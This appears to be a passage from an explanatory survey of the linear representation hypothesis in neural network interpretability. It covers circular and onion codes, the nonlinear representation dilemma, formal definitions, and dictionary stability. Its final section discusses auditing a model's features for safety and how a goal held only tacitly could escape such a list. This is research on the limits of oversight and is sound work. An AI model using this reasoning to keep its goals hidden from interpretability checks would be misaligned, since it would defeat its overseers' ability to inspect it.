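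Olah also explained why older evidence for directions still counts. A probe or steering vector targets one property the researcher chose in advance, such as Tuesday. Tuesday would have its own ray within a continuous collection of rays, as orange does among the hues. A successful Tuesday probe is compatible with both a separate Tuesday feature and a weekday feature that contains a Tuesday ray. By the same reasoning, the many successful probes are weak evidence that features are one-dimensional.

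The ray argument applies only to some shapes. If length stands for intensity, no two values can lie on the same ray from the origin. The cone of weekdays meets this condition, but a number stored on a straight line through the origin does not, and neither does an onion representation. Olah also warned against looking only at the leading principal components. The remaining components can look like noise but still be essential, because they may keep neighbouring values far enough apart for the network to distinguish them. In that case, the plane containing a circle would be too small a unit of analysis.

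Engels and colleagues also make the stronger claim that their circles are the fundamental unit of computation in calendar arithmetic. Later results on Llama-3.1-8B count against this, because the calendar circles in that model may only store the day or month while the addition happens elsewhere.

### Redefining features after the fact

Defenders of the hypothesis can keep refining it in this way until nothing counts against it. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this problem in the 2024 essay that separated the strong form from the weak one. The strong form is testable only if a feature is a direction with a specific function in the network. Any mechanism that is hard to describe with such directions is then evidence against the strong form, and Smith counted the weekday circles as an example. A defender can always reply with a vaguer definition of "feature", which Smith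 called a common move.

Lee and colleagues similarly complain that the weak form requires only some features to be directions, so its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying they did not mean that feature.

The revision by Engels and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires features to be low-dimensional, irreducible and nearly perpendicular to one another. But it does so only if the number of dimensions is limited. If a feature could have as many dimensions as the activation space, the whole activation could count as a single feature, and the hypothesis would fit every network.

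Smith identified a second assumption that often accompanies the strong form: monosemanticity, the idea that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand in isolation. A network could compute entirely with directions and still violate it. It might, for example, count how often it has repeated some internal step. The count would have a clear function but match nothing in the input or output, so a researcher who read the texts that activate it would probably not recognise it. Smith had seen a milder case in small language models, where some dictionary elements distinguished singular from plural in one grammatical task, although the texts that activated them most suggested a narrower role.

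In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it had been too cautious and that its title should have called the hypothesis wrong instead of saying it "could be wrong". The main reason was a regress that doesn't depend on circular or onion representations. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith thinks this refutes any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. The bare claim that networks compute with directions is easier to defend, though Smith doubts that too.

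The regress is a good argument against treating a list of labelled features as a complete explanation, but a weaker one against features themselves. A researcher can trace how earlier layers compute a feature and how later layers use it without assuming that the feature understands anything.

### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's other argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a price explicitly, because one cell holds it. A system represents something tacitly if its behavior reflects that thing even though no part of the system stands for it.

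A chess player might move a knight correctly by consulting a stored rule, but something must apply that rule. If applying it required another stored rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the system has to behave correctly without consulting one. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it picks one move over another because of the results of a very deep search. Some variable will record the choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. On this view, circuits may be more fundamental than features, and features may be something that circuits sometimes produce.

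Tacit representation would be a more serious problem for the feature picture than circular and onion codes. Those codes are explicit, so a better account of their format can accommodate them, but if the network represents something only tacitly, there is no format to describe.

However, the evidence for it in language models is thin. AlphaZero's search is a conventional program that runs outside the neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A more modest example may be the conversion of 14 into February in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers have found the number and the month in the activations, but the rule that connects them is presumably only in the weights. Researchers could still study such a rule by examining the neurons that carry out the conversion, but it would not appear in a list of directions in activation space.

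### Mechanisms that linear methods overlook

Csordás and colleagues are more concerned with methods than with the word "feature". They argue that the field is converging on techniques such as swapping subspaces, adding vectors and training sparse autoencoders, which can find only linear codes. Researchers who use only these techniques will miss any mechanism that relies on nonlinear codes.

Their own experiment is a clear example, because the searches for subspaces found almost nothing in small networks that solved the task. The researchers knew that the network had to store the sequence, so they could tell from an accuracy of 0% that they should look for another code. A poor reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder trained without labels is a less specific warning, because it can have many causes.

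It is harder to judge how often this happens in large models. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their larger networks learned separate subspaces, but suggest that language models might still develop something like an onion because they handle an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. In the small networks, though, limited space led to an onion only when the network also had feedback. The argument is therefore weak support for expecting onions in transformers, though it is a good reason to test nonlinear alternatives when a linear method fails.

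### Why unlimited flexibility proves nothing

Existing theory allows nonlinear features. As Csordás and colleagues point out, any invertible function can convert a network's state into a list of features. A researcher can then change one feature at a time and convert the list back into a state. Their account of the onion uses an approximately invertible function. But if researchers can choose any invertible function, an experiment can confirm almost any hypothesis.

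*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. As in distributed alignment search, the researcher maps activations to new coordinates, assigns some of these to each variable in the algorithm, and swaps variables between inputs. But the "alignment map" φ may be any invertible function, not just a rotation. After the swap, the researcher applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm would.

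Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on φ, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output results from some activation. (Their definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs.)

A lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to all 49 weekday questions and gives each question its own activation, with no pattern among them. A researcher claims that the network stores the starting day and the duration as separate variables, and defines a map φ that sends the activation for "two days from Monday" to the pair (Monday, 2), and likewise for the other questions. To swap Monday for Friday, the researcher changes the pair to (Friday, 2), and φ⁻¹ returns the memorised activation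 for "two days from Friday". The network answers "Sunday", as predicted, and every other swap also works. Yet the network has no separate variable for the day, because the researcher put that variable into φ, which is itself a table with 49 entries.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that this problem occurs in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough map, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. The researchers could also match the smallest trained Pythia models to an algorithm that does the task, even though those models can't do it. In a simpler task with a small network, linear maps made the first layer look like the best match for the algorithm, but this difference between layers disappeared with more powerful maps.

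They call the result a dilemma because linear maps avoid the problem but miss nonlinear codes, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. They also observed that the map needed for a perfect match got simpler as training progressed, which suggests that the map's complexity may be more informative than its accuracy.

By that standard, the onion claim has content. For a network with 64 entries, the onion intervention learns 30 token vectors and four lists of scaling parameters, or 34 × 64 = 2,176 numbers. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free parameters, so the nonlinear description is hardly more flexible than the linear one. The intervention can also fail. Csordás and colleagues report that it worked significantly worse on small networks trained without feedback. Testing the number helix on shuffled numbers was a similar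 check. A nonlinear claim is credible if its map is simple and the same method fails on some other networks or labels.

### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

Several papers from 2026 try to make the hypothesis precise. Lee and colleagues want researchers to stop asking whether it is true in general. Each claim should specify a model, a layer, a feature, a set of inputs and an acceptable error ε. The feature is then linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

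average loss of (W · h + b) ≤ ε

where h is the activation and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the feature's true value. This covers only what they call the formation of a representation. A separate claim about its use requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong form. Their survey doesn't mention that the circle meets the condition in their own definition. They allow W to produce one score per category, with the highest score as the prediction. If the days are at the corners of a heptagon, W can contain each day's direction, and the right day then always gets the highest score. The second token of an onion code fails the condition at ε = 0, because the difference between two tokens' scores is again a single linear probe. The definition thus admits circles and excludes onions,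 roughly as Olah did.

It also allows a model to represent some relations linearly but not others. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for those whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive. A yes-or-no verdict on the hypothesis would hide this difference.

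Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations has four parts: an object such as a vector or a plane, a procedure that finds the object, a property of the object, and a group of transformations that merely redescribe the same representation. The claim is well defined only if the property stays the same under those transformations.

Suppose a redescription doubles the first coordinate of every activation. In the earlier example, the vector for "cat" changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the vector for "happy" from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8). The first coordinate of the cat probe must halve to compensate, so the probe changes from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75). It still returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so the claim that a probe can separate the two still holds. But the cosine similarity of the two vectors rises from 0.6 to 0.83, so a claim about the angle between them makes sense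 only if one rules out such stretching.

Whether a multidimensional feature counts as separable, and so reducible, also depends on treating lengths and angles in activation space as meaningful. A feature whose activations fall equally often on the four corners of a square separates into two independent coordinates. Stretching the square to twice its length along one diagonal turns it into a rhombus, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The separability index of Engels and colleagues rises from 0 to 1 bit, although an invertible linear map can undo the stretch.

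In ordinary attention, one can stretch all of a head's query vectors along one axis and shrink its key vectors along that axis by the same factor. The dot products and the model's outputs stay the same, but the angles between keys change, so those angles are not a property of the function the model computes. This argument doesn't rule out measuring angles in the residual stream, because the rescaling leaves it unchanged.

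Yao and colleagues discuss the objection that training produces one particular network, and its geometry is a fact about that network. They agree, but reply that a researcher must then show that the geometry is stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. Their framework clarifies what claims about circles mean, but not which of them are true.

Garg and colleagues give formulas for how many dimensions a network needs to represent features linearly, and how many it needs if the features must also be read linearly. The table shows both for m possible features with at most k active at once.

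| Requirement | Dimensions needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Linear representation with any decoder | k · log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear representation and linear access | at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k); k² · log m is enough |

With a million possible features, going from 10 active features to 20 multiplies the first formula by 1.9 and the two formulas for linear access by 2.9 and 4. The formulas for linear access grow faster because interference from the active features adds up. To keep a probe's total error below ε, the leakage from each of the k active features must stay below about ε/k, and the number of dimensions this requires grows with the square of k/ε. Adding a ReLU and a constant to the probe doesn't noticeably improve this.

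A network with limited dimensions could represent features linearly without keeping them linearly accessible. The failure of a linear probe is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the features no longer combine by addition.

Garg and colleagues also show that linear features don't need to be arranged as neatly as people often assume. In their example, each feature has a unit vector, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Two more unit vectors, p and q, are nearly perpendicular to all of these and to each other. Each feature's representation vector is its unit vector plus 3p, and its probe is its unit vector plus 3q. The representation vectors all have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to one another, and each probe has a similarity of only about 0.1 to its own feature's representation vector. Yet every probe still reads its own feature and almost nothing else. Such arrangements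 are impossible if all the representation vectors and probes have a length close to 1. Linear representation and access therefore don't imply that features are nearly perpendicular. Both versions of the superposition hypothesis require this, so they make an additional assumption about networks. Garg and colleagues leave it to future work to formalise the codes that Engels and Csordás found and to calculate their capacity.

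### A search for atomic features

In the discussion of the essay, Smith noted that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that there is a fixed set of true features and that large enough sparse autoencoders should converge on it, but knew of no evidence for this, even in artificial examples. Peng and colleagues derive a similar prediction from their theory of atoms and test it.

Peng and colleagues' "recovery principle" concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. Under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with m elements still contains every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms ranked below the top m. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a small vocabulary. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more useful than one word for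 the pair, even to someone who sees them together every day, because with only the combined word they would need a clumsy phrase for a tree on its own.

They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 elements on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two elements as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

- About 70% of the elements in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.
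- Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their elements. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- General features sometimes disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in large ones. One element for the prefix "a" gave way to elements for "ab", "ap" and so on, but the largest dictionary had both kinds. The gap vanished when smaller dictionaries could use more elements at once.

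This is good evidence that such dictionaries are more stable than many researchers had thought. It is weaker evidence that atoms are the basic units, because the first result would also occur if the elements tiled a curve. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with eight evenly spaced elements and a larger one uses 24. Each of the eight is within 7.5° of an element in the larger dictionary, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.99. All eight would count as persistent features, even though their positions on the circle are arbitrary.

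Peng and colleagues consider curved representations compatible with their theory, because atoms with correlated strengths can produce a curve even when their directions are unrelated. For example, suppose each weekday has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and every mention of a day activates that day's direction at strength 1 and those of its two neighbours at 0.5. The resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.67 for neighbouring days, 0.17 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart, so they form a loop in calendar order. In Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries, small groups of elements reproduced curves for dates and colours.

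This account fits the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, which seem to be separate states in a ring. It is less convincing for a character count, where neighbouring values blend into one another and a curve is a much shorter description. The theory also has not yet been tested on the kind of activations in which researchers found the circles. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step.

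### Listing every feature and checking it

The dispute matters for AI safety because of a proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether each one is safe. Smith traces the proposal to *Toy Models of Superposition* and later work, and argues that it needs both the strong form and monosemanticity. If either fails, the list could omit something dangerous in the model, or include it without anyone recognising it.

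Multidimensional features would make such a list more complicated but still usable. One entry could describe the whole weekday circle, though a reviewer would have to check a range of values instead of a single label. An onion code would be harder to handle, because the entry for a token's direction would not show where in the sequence the token occurs. Tacit representation would make the plan fail. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, although they don't represent that goal internally. If a model pursued a goal in this way, the goal would not appear on the list, and every entry could be harmless.

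The plan would face a practical obstacle even if every feature were a direction. In the same issue of *Circuits Updates*, Olah describes an autoencoder that found 13 million features in one of Anthropic's models, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood has at least a hundred of these. Olah concludes that at least a hundred times as many features probably remain to be found, and that the rarest might be effectively impossible to find. The recovery principle doesn't remove this obstacle, because if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Simulations recovered far more than this guaranteed number.

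Csordás and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to certify a model as safe has to look for unsafe mechanisms without assuming what form they take. Smith distinguishes this from the more modest goal of showing that a model contains a worrying feature. The weak form is sufficient for that, because finding one such feature is enough. The strong form is necessary when someone concludes that a model has no worrying features because a search found none.
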